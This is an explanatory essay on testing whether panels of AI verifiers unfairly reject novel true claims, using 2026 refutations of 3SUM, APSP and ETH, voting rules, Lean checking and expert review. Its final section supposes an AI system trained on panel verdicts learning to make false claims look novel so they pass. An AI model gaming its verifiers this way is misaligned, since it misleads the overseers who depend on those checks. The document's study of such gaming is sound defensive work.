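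Three results from October 2026 about how fast computers can solve certain problems would make good test items. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and under the 3SUM hypothesis no method could bring the exponent below 2. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and under the APSP hypothesis no method could bring the exponent below 3. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses with exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP, using an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered.

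The third result concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for each of three switches, and at least one of them must be in its named position. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) said the time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with n. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

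### Deciding what was unexpected

Notes from before the discovery show that these refutations were unexpected. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two complexity theorists, Bill Gasarch printed notes he had written about two years earlier. In them he called all three hypotheses "widely believed". The notes also show that the evidence for the hypotheses was thin, mainly that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed.

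One person's unpublished notes are a small sample of opinion, and some specialists were still looking for faster methods. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried an approach like Claude's with other algebraic identities, without success. Researchers would get a better novelty score by asking several experts for the probability of each claim before anyone announces a result. Nobody knows which conjectures will be resolved next, so researchers would have to collect probabilities for many open problems and wait for results.

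Gasarch's post also suggests a conventional claim to compare with the refutations. The unique games conjecture, the last of his four favorite assumptions about which problems are hard, turned out to be true. The conjecture is roughly that, for certain problems, even finding a good approximate solution is hard. OpenAI's proof was among 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems that the company released in early October, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The proof and the refutations are of similar age and come from the same company, which removes some differences that could be mistaken for an effect of novelty. But complexity theorists had argued for years about whether the conjecture was true, so a panel of experts might place it in the middle of the scale.

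### False claims to match the true ones

Without false claims, a panel that accepted everything would get a perfect score. The same two conjectures can supply some:

| | Novel | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| True | A refutation of ETH | A proof of the unique games conjecture |
| False | A refutation of the unique games conjecture | A proof of ETH |

A verifier that always followed prior opinion would get both unique games claims right and both ETH claims wrong. A researcher who had only the top row might notice that the verifier rejects novel claims but miss that it also accepts bad proofs of familiar ones.

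Each false claim needs an argument that looks as serious as the one for a true claim. The simplest way to get one is to damage a correct proof, for example by changing a constant so that a later inequality fails. The researchers may not know whether the altered statement is false, so they have to ask the verifiers whether the argument proves it. For instance, Gasarch suggests that theorists could now conjecture that no 3SUM algorithm has an exponent below 1.5. A paper claiming an exponent of 1.4 might be right even if its proof fails, so it can serve as a false item only if the researchers ask about its proof.

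Verifiers may also be able to spot damaged proofs from their wording. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined yes-or-no questions that other researchers had generated from news reports to test forecasting. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of one set correctly by exploiting shortcuts in the questions. Designers of a verifier test could run a similar classifier on their items and rewrite any set in which it can separate true claims from false ones. They should do this separately for novel and conventional claims, since clumsily worded false claims in only one group would distort the comparison.

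### Machine-checked theorems

Machine-checked proofs are the most reliable external check on theorems. Anthropic used Lean, a proof-checking program like Isabelle, to certify the 3SUM and APSP results. OpenAI and Anthropic each produced a Lean proof that ETH is false. Researchers could find more items on Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks records for algorithms and labels each new bound as claimed, human verified or Lean verified.

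A short program can confirm the Jacobian counterexample, but the ETH and 3SUM results need a proof, because running the algorithms can't replace one. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the fastest version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. For 3SUM with a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would save less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method had no overhead.

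A Lean certificate covers only the exact statement formalized in Lean. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes. Szeider checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound, which still refutes ETH. The test should therefore use the weaker bound, because the certificate can't show that a verifier is wrong to doubt the stronger one.

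The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let a bogus proof pass. Researchers should recheck every item on a repaired version before counting a rejection as false.

Theorems with several proofs let us vary the method while keeping the conclusion fixed. Within days of the ETH announcements, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Alman and Vassilevska Williams obtained their 3SUM result through matrix multiplication, and *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (2026) gives a different proof. If a panel accepted the standard proof of a theorem but rejected an unusual one that was equally clear and correct, the method would have to be the reason,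 since the conclusion is the same.

However, a certificate for the theorem does not certify every written proof of it. A verifier that rejects a written proof because of a real gap is right, even though the theorem is true. Researchers would need mathematicians to check each written version step by step, or a formal proof that follows it closely. A panel might also reject a proof because it is hard to read. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate ETH, called the first version that OpenAI sent him completely unreadable, and that his group prepared a clearer one before the release.

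The theorems people choose to formalize are also an unusual sample. A September post on Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that few computer science theorems had been formalized in Lean because their formal proofs would be far longer than the written ones. Results with a Lean proof may therefore be more famous, or easier to spell out in full, than the claims a research panel usually receives. And no set of theorems can show how a panel would treat a surprising experiment in biology.

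### Findings from after the training data ends

Recent experimental findings would fill that gap. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) contains 405 tasks built from physics, chemistry and biology studies published after March 31, 2025. Given a description of each experiment, models predicted the outcome correctly 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. To test a verifier with these tasks, researchers would show it each result and the supporting data, then ask whether the conclusion is correct.

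The experts' predictions could also supply the novelty score. Sehwag and colleagues asked the experts how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The ratings and predictions together would separate unexpected outcomes, which experts called predictable and then got wrong, from outcomes that are only new, which experts called unpredictable and so had no firm expectation about.

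These items have a weaker external check than theorems do, because the answer key in *SciPredict* records what each study reported, and a published result can be false. A test of false rejection should therefore use only findings that another laboratory has reproduced. This requirement may favor results that are cheap to repeat. Replication also takes time, so newer models will probably have read about the findings by the time they are reproduced.

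A model may have already seen the answer to any recent item, including the October refutations, a problem called leakage. Developers state a cutoff date for each model's training data, but Paleka and colleagues call these dates a guideline rather than a guarantee. For example, GPT-4o denied knowing about a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, but gave the right date when told that its cutoff was a month later than it had said. Paleka and colleagues add that it could have guessed the date, because newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October.

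*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) estimated models' cutoffs by asking them 1,713 questions about dated news events and looking for sudden drops in the quality of the answers. Grok-4 gave its own cutoff as November 2023, but it answered well on events up to late 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, and refused nearly half the questions about the months in between. A single cutoff date can't describe such a model, because it knows only some of the events from those months.

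A safer rule is to use only claims that became public after the model's release. By this standard, some items in *SciPredict* are too old for the newest models it tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late 2025. Models released before October 2026 can't have learned about the three refutations from public text. The rule is less firm for models that run only on a company's servers, as Pęzik and colleagues point out, and instructions added after release can contain recent facts. Web search also has to be off, because date limits can let later information through. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, they prominently saw the city's virology institute, which became world news only with the pandemic.

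Leakage would probably hide a novelty penalty rather than create one, because surprising discoveries get more coverage than expected ones. A verifier trained on reports of the ETH refutation would accept it for that reason alone. To catch this, researchers could first ask each verifier whether ETH is true, without showing it the proof, and drop the item if it answers correctly. The opposite error arises if the conventional claims are older than the novel ones. Verifiers would then accept the conventional theorems more easily because they were in the training data, which would look like a penalty on novelty.

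### One claim, two framings

For the third source of items, researchers take one true claim with one proof and write two introductions, one that makes the claim sound expected and one that makes it sound surprising. Both versions are equally true and difficult, so researchers don't have to match different claims, and any difference in rejections comes from the framing.

Both introductions should be accurate, because a well-read verifier might notice a lie about what experts believe. The 3SUM paper makes this possible because all of its results follow from one theorem about computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. The first introduction could present the theorem as a refinement of an algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. The second could add that, by known arguments, the theorem refutes the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. Both descriptions are true,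 and in both cases the verifier judges only the theorem.

Suppose a panel judges 200 true claims in both versions, in separate sessions. It rejects 14 of them only when they sound surprising and 4 only when they sound expected. The difference is 10 claims in 200, or 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 9. Claims that get the same verdict twice don't affect the difference, so the interval is narrower than it would typically be with two separate groups of 200.

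Framing pairs measure how a panel responds to a sentence in its prompt, which may differ from how it responds to expectations learned in training. A verifier trained on material about the 3SUM hypothesis might infer the consequence and reject the theorem just as often under the first introduction. The pairs would then show no difference even though the panel penalizes novel claims. A verifier that can't finish the check may also be right to treat the second introduction as evidence against the theorem. The pairs can therefore establish that expectations affect verdicts, but not how many true discoveries a panel would reject in normal use.

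### Working out the penalty

Suppose that a panel has judged 200 novel and 200 conventional truths from the first two sources. It rejects 30 of the novel ones (15%) and 12 of the conventional ones (6%), a penalty of 9 points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary from one sample of claims to another, is

√(0.15 × 0.85/200 + 0.06 × 0.94/200) ≈ 0.030, or 3 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 3 to 15 points. That looks like good evidence of a penalty, until the claims are split by difficulty:

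| | Novel truths rejected | Conventional truths rejected | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 4 of 80 (5.0%) | 6 of 160 (3.8%) | 1.3 points |
| Hard to check | 26 of 120 (21.7%) | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 6.7 points |
| All | 30 of 200 (15.0%) | 12 of 200 (6.0%) | 9.0 points |

Hard claims make up 60% of the novel claims but only 20% of the conventional ones. The panel rejects hard claims more often than easy ones, whether they are novel or conventional, so this imbalance alone creates part of the gap. Giving the two levels of difficulty equal weight reduces the penalty to (1.25 + 6.67)/2, or about 4 points. The 95% interval is wide, from about −3 to 11, mostly because there are only 40 hard conventional claims. The interval includes zero, so the data no longer show whether the panel penalizes novel claims.

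The penalty also depends on how much weight hard claims get. It is 4.5 points if they get 60%, their share of the novel truths, and 2.3 points if they get 20%, their share of the conventional ones. Researchers should choose the weights before they see the verdicts, or they could pick whichever answer they prefer.

Researchers also need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the panel. If claims were classed as hard because the panel's members often rejected them, unfairly rejected claims would end up in the hard group, and adjusting for difficulty would remove some of the penalty. One alternative is to time experts as they check each proof. Another is the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the written one, which gives a rough idea of how much the written proof leaves for the reader to fill in.

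A larger and better balanced sample would give a clearer answer. With these rejection rates and equal numbers of easy and hard claims, researchers would need about 950 novel and 950 conventional truths for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point penalty. October's famous refutations can supply only a few of the novel truths, so most would have to come from lesser-known results, such as counterexamples to minor conjectures that a short program can confirm.

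Related claims also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. The 3SUM and APSP refutations rest on the same algorithm, so a verifier that misunderstands it will probably reject both. If the 200 claims of each kind come in groups of four, and verdicts within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the formula that Kohli used for judges gives 200/(1 + 3 × 0.3), so the 200 claims are equivalent to about 105 independent ones. The interval for the unadjusted penalty would then widen from 3–15 points to about 1–17 points.

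### Getting the panel effect from stored verdicts

If the researchers kept every vote, they can use the same data to measure what the panel adds to its members' penalties. Suppose the panel has three members, uses majority rule, and has also judged 200 false claims of each kind. The table shows how many claims received each number of votes to reject.

| Votes to reject | Novel, true | Conventional, true | Novel, false | Conventional, false |
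|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 138 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 45 | 50 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 40 | 46 |
| 3 | 15 | 4 | 140 | 110 |

Members cast 45 + 30 + 45 = 120 of a possible 600 votes to reject the novel truths, so the average member rejected 20% of them. They cast 78 of 600 votes to reject the conventional truths, or 13%. The members' average penalty is therefore 7 points. The majority's penalty is 9 points before the difficulty adjustment, so the panel effect is 9 − 7 = +2 points.

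Nobody has to run the panel again to see what another voting rule would have done:

| | Novel truths rejected | Conventional truths rejected | Penalty | Panel effect | Novel false claims accepted | Conventional false claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 20% | 13% | 7 | n/a | 14.7% | 25.7% |
| Majority | 15% | 6% | 9 | +2 | 10% | 22% |
| Unanimity | 37.5% | 31% | 6.5 | −0.5 | 4% | 10% |
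| Any-one | 7.5% | 2% | 5.5 | −1.5 | 30% | 45% |

In these invented votes, unanimity has a smaller penalty than majority rule but rejects more than twice as many novel truths.

The 95% interval for the majority's panel effect is about −1 to 5 points, roughly half as wide as the interval for the penalty, because the panel effect compares the panel with its own members on the same claims. When all three members agree, the panel's verdict is the same as theirs, so only split votes contribute to the effect. A study too small to measure the penalty well may still give a useful estimate of the panel effect.

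To adjust for difficulty here too, the researchers would calculate both penalties separately for easy and hard claims, weight the two levels as before, and subtract one penalty from the other. If they want to recommend the best-performing rule, they should choose it on half of the claims and report its results on the other half, to avoid inflating its measured gains. To study discussion as well, they would have to record further verdicts after each verifier reconsiders alone and after the group talks.

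### Reporting false acceptances by novelty

In the example, the majority rejects novel truths 9 percentage points more often than conventional ones, but it also accepts novel falsehoods 12 points less often. Reporting only the first figure would make the panel look worse at judging novel claims. The 12-point difference would also be hidden if all 400 false claims were pooled into a single false-acceptance rate (16%).

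Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, offers a way to separate strictness from skill. Its measure of skill, d′, is

Φ⁻¹(share of true claims accepted) − Φ⁻¹(share of false claims accepted),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For novel claims, the majority accepts 85% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, so d′ is 1.04 + 1.28, or 2.32. For conventional claims the shares are 94% and 22%, and d′ is 2.33. The panel tells true from false equally well in both groups but demands more of novel claims. That extra strictness can be reasonable if most novel claims are false.

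If the panel had accepted 22% of the false claims in both groups, d′ for novel claims would have been only 1.81. The panel would then have rejected more of the true claims when they were novel without also rejecting more of the false ones, which no prior probability could justify. The penalty is 9 points in both this hypothetical case and the actual one, so they can be distinguished only by how often the panel accepts false claims.

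### What would count against the hypothesis

Failing to find a penalty does not rule one out. The adjusted interval in the example, −3 to 11 points, is compatible with no penalty and also with one large enough to make the panel reject many discoveries. Before collecting any verdicts, the researchers should state the smallest penalty that would matter to someone using the panel. If they chose 3 points, an adjusted interval of −2 to 2 would count against the hypothesis that the panel penalizes novelty. With rejection rates like those above, an interval that narrow would require about 1,800 true claims of each kind.

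Panels might not make the problem worse, even if every verifier has a penalty. If the members' average penalty were 8 points and the majority's were 3, with an interval for the panel effect entirely below zero, voting would be canceling much of the members' bias. Replacing the panel with a single member's verdict would then increase the penalty on average.

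## Ways to reduce the penalty and what they cost

An overseer who wants a panel to accept more novel true claims has to either tolerate more false acceptances or arrange extra checking. Suppose a panel of three independent verifiers judges 1,000 novel claims, of which 100 are true. As in the earlier voting example, each verifier accepts 60% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. The table shows the results, assuming experts never make mistakes.

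| Procedure | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Expert reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 65 | 25 | 0 |
| Any-one | 94 | 244 | 0 |
| Majority, plus experts for claims with one acceptance | 94 | 25 | 248 |
| Unanimity, plus experts for every split vote | 94 | 1 | 315 |

Majority voting rejects 35 of the 100 true claims. The any-one rule accepts 29 of those 35, but it also accepts 219 more false claims. Experts can recover the same 29 by reviewing the 248 claims that exactly one verifier accepted, which is between eight and nine reviews for each true claim recovered. They could also remove 24 false claims by reviewing the 67 that two verifiers accepted.

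Sending split votes to experts helps only if the verifiers disagree. Three copies of one verifier would unanimously reject 40 of the true claims, so the experts would never see them. An overseer can test for this by giving experts a random sample of unanimous rejections. In a sample of 200, the experts should find about two true claims if the verifiers are independent and about nine if they are copies.

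Counting the same votes differently takes less work than other remedies, but reweighting the votes and applying the Surprisingly Popular rule brought little or no reliable gain in the tests described earlier. Those other remedies change how much support a claim needs or give the panel better evidence.

### Letting one supporter carry a claim forward

Venture capital firms often use an any-one rule for their riskiest investments. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest American firms and received answers from 35. For startups at the earliest stage, 60% of the firms let a single partner approve an investment whatever the others thought, and another 30% allowed it unless someone vetoed it. They mostly switched to majority or unanimity rules for more mature companies.

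Malenko and colleagues explain this with a model in which each partner can judge a different feature of a startup, such as its technology or its managers. If extreme values are common enough, a huge success usually has one outstanding feature and several mediocre ones, so it gets only one vote and loses under majority rule. In their numerical example, a fund with five partners makes 25 investments. The chance that at least one returns ten times the money is 55.7% if one supporter is enough, 20.2% under majority rule and 15% under unanimity. *Catching outliers*, the later version of the paper, concludes that requiring more agreement is better when extreme successes are rarer.

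The argument applies only partly to AI verifiers. A startup can succeed despite serious flaws, but a single serious flaw invalidates a proof. An investor can lose no more than the stake, while accepting a false claim may do far more harm than accepting a true one does good. Support from a single verifier is therefore a better reason to examine a claim further than to accept it.

Real investment records show the same trade-off, though less clearly. Fitzgerald and Ray's *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (2025) compares two groups of applicants to an American startup accelerator: 48 that got in on their average score from the judges, and 63 that would have got in if their highest single score had counted instead. The first group was less likely to go out of business, but there was some evidence that the second included more very large successes. Only the first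 group received the accelerator's investment, which may partly explain why they survived more often.

Voters may also become more cautious when one yes vote is enough for approval. Piezunka and Schilke, in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, had 140 business students vote on nine startups in small teams. Students who knew their team needed two votes to invest approved 3.9 startups on average, while those who knew one vote was enough approved only 2.9. With five independent voters and every startup equally likely to get a yes vote, lowering the requirement from two votes to one would raise the share of startups funded from 72% to 94% if nobody changed their behavior, but only to 85% if the approval rate fell as it did in the study. AI verifiers might react similarly if the prompt mentions the voting rule, and developers can avoid this with no downside by leaving it out.

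Some research funders limit how often a reviewer can overrule the panel. Feliciani's *Wildcard in the review panel* describes "golden tickets", which let each reviewer fund one proposal per call even if the rest of the panel objects. Two foundations use them in some calls, but there is little evidence on how well they work, because each call produces very few projects that the panel would otherwise have rejected. In the example with 1,000 claims, giving each verifier ten tickets would limit the experts to 30 reviews. Those reviews would recover only three or four truths unless the verifiers could tell which of the claims they alone accepted were most promising.

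### Limiting how many valid results the panel rejects

A panel could require fewer acceptances for novel claims than for conventional ones, but this doesn't always reduce the total harm from errors, and choosing thresholds to minimize harm may increase the penalty. For the 1,000 claims above, Li and Hai's threshold rule already requires only a majority if the two errors are equally bad, but it requires unanimity if a false acceptance is twice as bad as a false rejection. With that same weighting, it would still require only a majority for conventional claims of which half are true. The panel would then accept 22% of novel truths and 97% of conventional ones, and the novelty penalty would grow from 32 points to 76.

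Another approach is to limit false rejections first and then reject as many invalid solutions as possible. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* does this with OSVerify, a system that looks for errors in two steps. A model first searches for possible errors in the whole solution, and then in smaller and smaller parts of it. A second set of calls examines each suspected error 16 times and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects a solution only if the share of verdicts confirming a serious error reaches a threshold. Checking one suspected error is easier than judging a whole proof, and the second step can discard the imaginary flaws that verifiers sometimes report.

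On research-level mathematics problems, with false rejections limited to 5%, OSVerify rejected 58% of invalid solutions. A vote among 16 judgments of the whole solution rejected 36%. The paper also gives a formula for the number of solutions that experts must read for each valid one they find:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f)),

where p is the share of solutions that are valid, r is the share of invalid solutions rejected, and f is the false-rejection rate. If 10% of solutions are valid, experts would read about seven solutions per valid one after the ordinary vote and five after OSVerify. Without any filter, they would read ten.

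The main drawback is the extra computation, especially when few false rejections are allowed. When none were allowed, checking each suspected error 30 times instead of 10 raised the share of invalid solutions rejected from 39% to 57%. But OSVerify also did better than voting when both used the same amount of text, so the extra calls seem to be a good use of a fixed amount of computation.

Separating serious errors from minor ones matters for new results too. OSVerify found real mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it checked, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. A panel that rejected every paper containing a real mistake would have rejected all 11, even though their main conclusions held after the mistakes were corrected. OSVerify also passed proofs of three open conjectures that experts later confirmed, so it can accept new results, but three cases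 are too few to estimate a false-rejection rate.

A panel that rejects few true claims overall can still reject a large share of the novel ones, so the rejection rate for novel truths needs a separate limit, tested on novel truths. To be 95% confident that the panel rejects fewer than 5% of them, researchers would need a random sample of at least 59 in which it rejected none. They would also need to set the threshold beforehand, using other solutions. The OSVerify results are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to measure performance.

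### Getting better evidence when verifiers disagree

A panel can save effort by gathering new evidence only when the vote is close. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven AI judges assess 3,241 computer programs. A single vote decided the outcome for 16% of them. For those programs, Shu ran a fifth of each program's tests and used the result instead of the majority vote. The panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6%.

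Close votes are a good place to look for false rejections. The panel rejected 34% of correct programs when the vote was close, compared with 7.5% otherwise. One program counted the n-digit numbers that begin or end with 1 using the formula 18 × 10ⁿ⁻², which is right whenever n is at least 2. It passed its tests, but four of the seven judges rejected it, one after making a mistake in its own derivation.

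However, the tests alone were right on 87.6% of all programs, so the judges' votes only made the result worse. Running the tests took about a twentieth of a second, while a single judge took almost six seconds. When an external check is this fast, an overseer should use it on everything. Saving it for close votes makes sense when the check is slow or expensive, such as a laboratory experiment, but many of the panel's errors will then go uncaught. In Shu's data, 370 of the 569 errors were on votes that weren't close. Unlike an experiment, running some of the tests could never reject a correct program, because Shu defined a correct program as one that passed the full set.

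If nobody can run a test, a judge can compare the verifiers' arguments. The classifier from He and colleagues relied mostly on how much support each side received. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that instead looks for the step where the arguments diverge. It splits each argument into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, producing a tree that branches wherever the models disagree. At each branch, a judge sees the shared reasoning and the next few steps on each side, then chooses the better-supported side.

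In the imagined panel on the Jacobian counterexample, the two models that did the algebra would agree up to the line where one of them made its mistake, and the judge would only have to check that line. The branch from the model that did no algebra would contain little besides the statement that the conjecture is still open.

On school mathematics problems where only a minority of models had the right answer, AgentAuditor chose that answer 65% of the time, compared with 7% for a judge that read the complete arguments. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor overturned it less than 3% of the time, and the judge did so 10% of the time. At these rates, AgentAuditor improves on majority voting if the minority is right more than once for every 24 times the majority is right. It also processed 45% less text than the judge.

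Yang and colleagues used small models, and their method's gain over majority voting on school mathematics shrank to less than one percentage point with the strongest of them. The method also can't help when no model on the panel produces the right argument. Their questions had known answers, and a judge might side with a minority less often when its conclusion contradicts the literature.

### Proof checkers and experiments

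Machine-checked proofs remove most of the penalty in mathematics. Lean applies the same logical rules to every step, so a refutation of a famous conjecture has to meet the same standard as a routine lemma. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what the author meant.

*FaithSieve* (2026) warns that an AI translating a claim into Lean may leave out an assumption, reverse an implication or weaken the conclusion until it becomes provable. A weakened statement can lead to a false acceptance. Mistranslation can also cause a false rejection, because a true claim translated into a false statement can't be proved. *AI4SLT* (2026), which formalized results in statistical learning theory, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of the AI's own checks. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposed ever more drastic changes to its proofs until a person found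 counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

Software can catch some bad translations. If a problem has only one answer, Lean should confirm only one, so *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) treats two confirmed answers as a sign that the translation is wrong. Most theorems don't have this form, and the paper notes that AI judges can be unreliable at comparing a formal statement with the original. A judge that rates the theorem as false might even reject the translation for that reason. But an expert's time is well spent checking the statement and its definitions, which is usually a much smaller job than checking a long proof.

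The overseer also has to decide whether to accept only the theorem or the whole paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The Lean proof and the written proof use different arguments in places. One estimate in the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five, so Lean has confirmed only a weaker estimate. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the written proof is wrong. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem but should check the written estimate before building on it.

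Formalizing a research proof is still expensive, according to *One-Sided Verification*, and much empirical work has no equivalent of formal proof checking. A written proof should contain everything needed to check it, but the events described in an experimental paper often can't be confirmed without repeating the work. Running the authors' code can confirm their calculations, but not that the data are real or that the instruments worked. In the simulated conference described earlier, AI reviewers gave good scores to papers whose experiments nobody had run.

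An overseer can still use the panel to choose which findings to replicate. In the opening example, about 12% of the claims that only one verifier accepts are true. If the same rates applied to experimental findings, replicating those claims would be worthwhile only if a true finding were worth more than the cost of about nine replications.

### When to keep a strict rule

There is a strong case for accepting a large novelty penalty when a false acceptance could do serious harm. Accepting a false claim that a drug is safe could injure many patients, while wrongly rejecting a true one may only delay the drug's use until further trials. *One-Sided Verification* points out that the same minor error may be acceptable in a proof sketch but cause a severe accident in production.

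For the 1,000 claims in the opening example, with no experts available, the best rule depends on Kuhle's D and V, the damage from a false claim and the value of a true one:

| Damage from a false claim compared with the value of a true one | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.13 times | Any-one |
| 0.13 to 1.8 times | Majority |
| 1.8 to 24 times | Unanimity |
| More than 24 times | Accept nothing without an external check |

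For example, moving from majority to unanimity gives up 43.2 true claims and avoids 24.3 false ones. This is worthwhile when 24.3 × D is greater than 43.2 × V, or when D is more than about 1.8 times V.

Strict checking can be worthwhile even when a wrong answer does only moderate harm. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that breaks an answer into steps, has AI judges check them, and withholds the answer if the steps don't pass. On difficult science questions, the underlying model's first answer was right 56% of the time. The system gave an answer in only 35% of attempts, but 88% of those answers were right. Per 100 attempts, it gave about 26 fewer right answers and 39 fewer wrong ones than the model's first answers. That is an improvement if a wrong answer does at least two thirds as much harm as a right one does good.

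Some answers were lost to formatting errors before any judge saw them. In a separate run on 100 problems, 52 ended without a verdict because the system failed to write the answer in the required form. Fixing such failures could recover correct answers without lowering the standard. A simpler system can also be strict. Gupta and colleagues asked the model each question eight times and kept only the answers it gave most consistently. At the same coverage and with a similar amount of generated text, 83% of those answers were right, too close to the more elaborate system's 88% for the study to tell which method was better.

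Letting authors resubmit rejected claims strengthens the case for a strict rule. If they could send each rejected claim to a fresh, independent panel, up to five panels in all, a unanimity rule would eventually pass about 70 of the 100 novel true claims and four or five of the 900 false ones. That is better on both counts than a single majority vote, which accepts 65 true claims and 25 false ones. If all five panels used majority rule, nearly all of the true claims would pass, but so would about 119 false ones.

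Resubmission helps much less when panels tend to reject the same claims. In the earlier example, where verifiers accept each claim in one half of the novel truths only 30% of the time, 13% of that half would pass within five attempts under unanimity. Many automated systems don't resubmit rejected claims at all. If a panel discards a correct answer during training or removes a true hypothesis from an AI system's list, the rejection may be final, which is a reason to use a more lenient rule or to store rejected claims for later review.

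### False claims presented as novel

Any special treatment for novel claims gives people a reason to make false claims look novel. Suppose that a panel uses majority rule for conventional claims and the any-one rule for novel ones, and that each verifier accepts 10% of false claims of either kind. A false claim has a 2.8% chance of passing if its author presents it as conventional and a 27.1% chance if its author presents it as novel. An AI system trained on the panel's verdicts could learn to make false claims look novel without anyone intending it, because training would reward the false claims that passed.

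It would help if someone other than the author decided which claims count as novel, but AI judges were unreliable at this in the tests described earlier. A human expert would be harder to fool but would make every claim more expensive to check.

A safer design gives apparently novel claims easier access to an expert or an external check, but not easier acceptance. A false claim that reaches this stage will usually fail, although it takes reviewers' time. If people added 900 false claims to the 1,000 in the opening example, experts would have to read 219 more claims with one acceptance and would find no more truths. They would do 16 reviews for each truth recovered, up from between eight and nine. An overseer could limit how many such reviews each author receives. In mathematics, the overseer could also ask for a machine-checked proof before using any expert's time, since presenting a false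 theorem as novel doesn't make it easier to prove.
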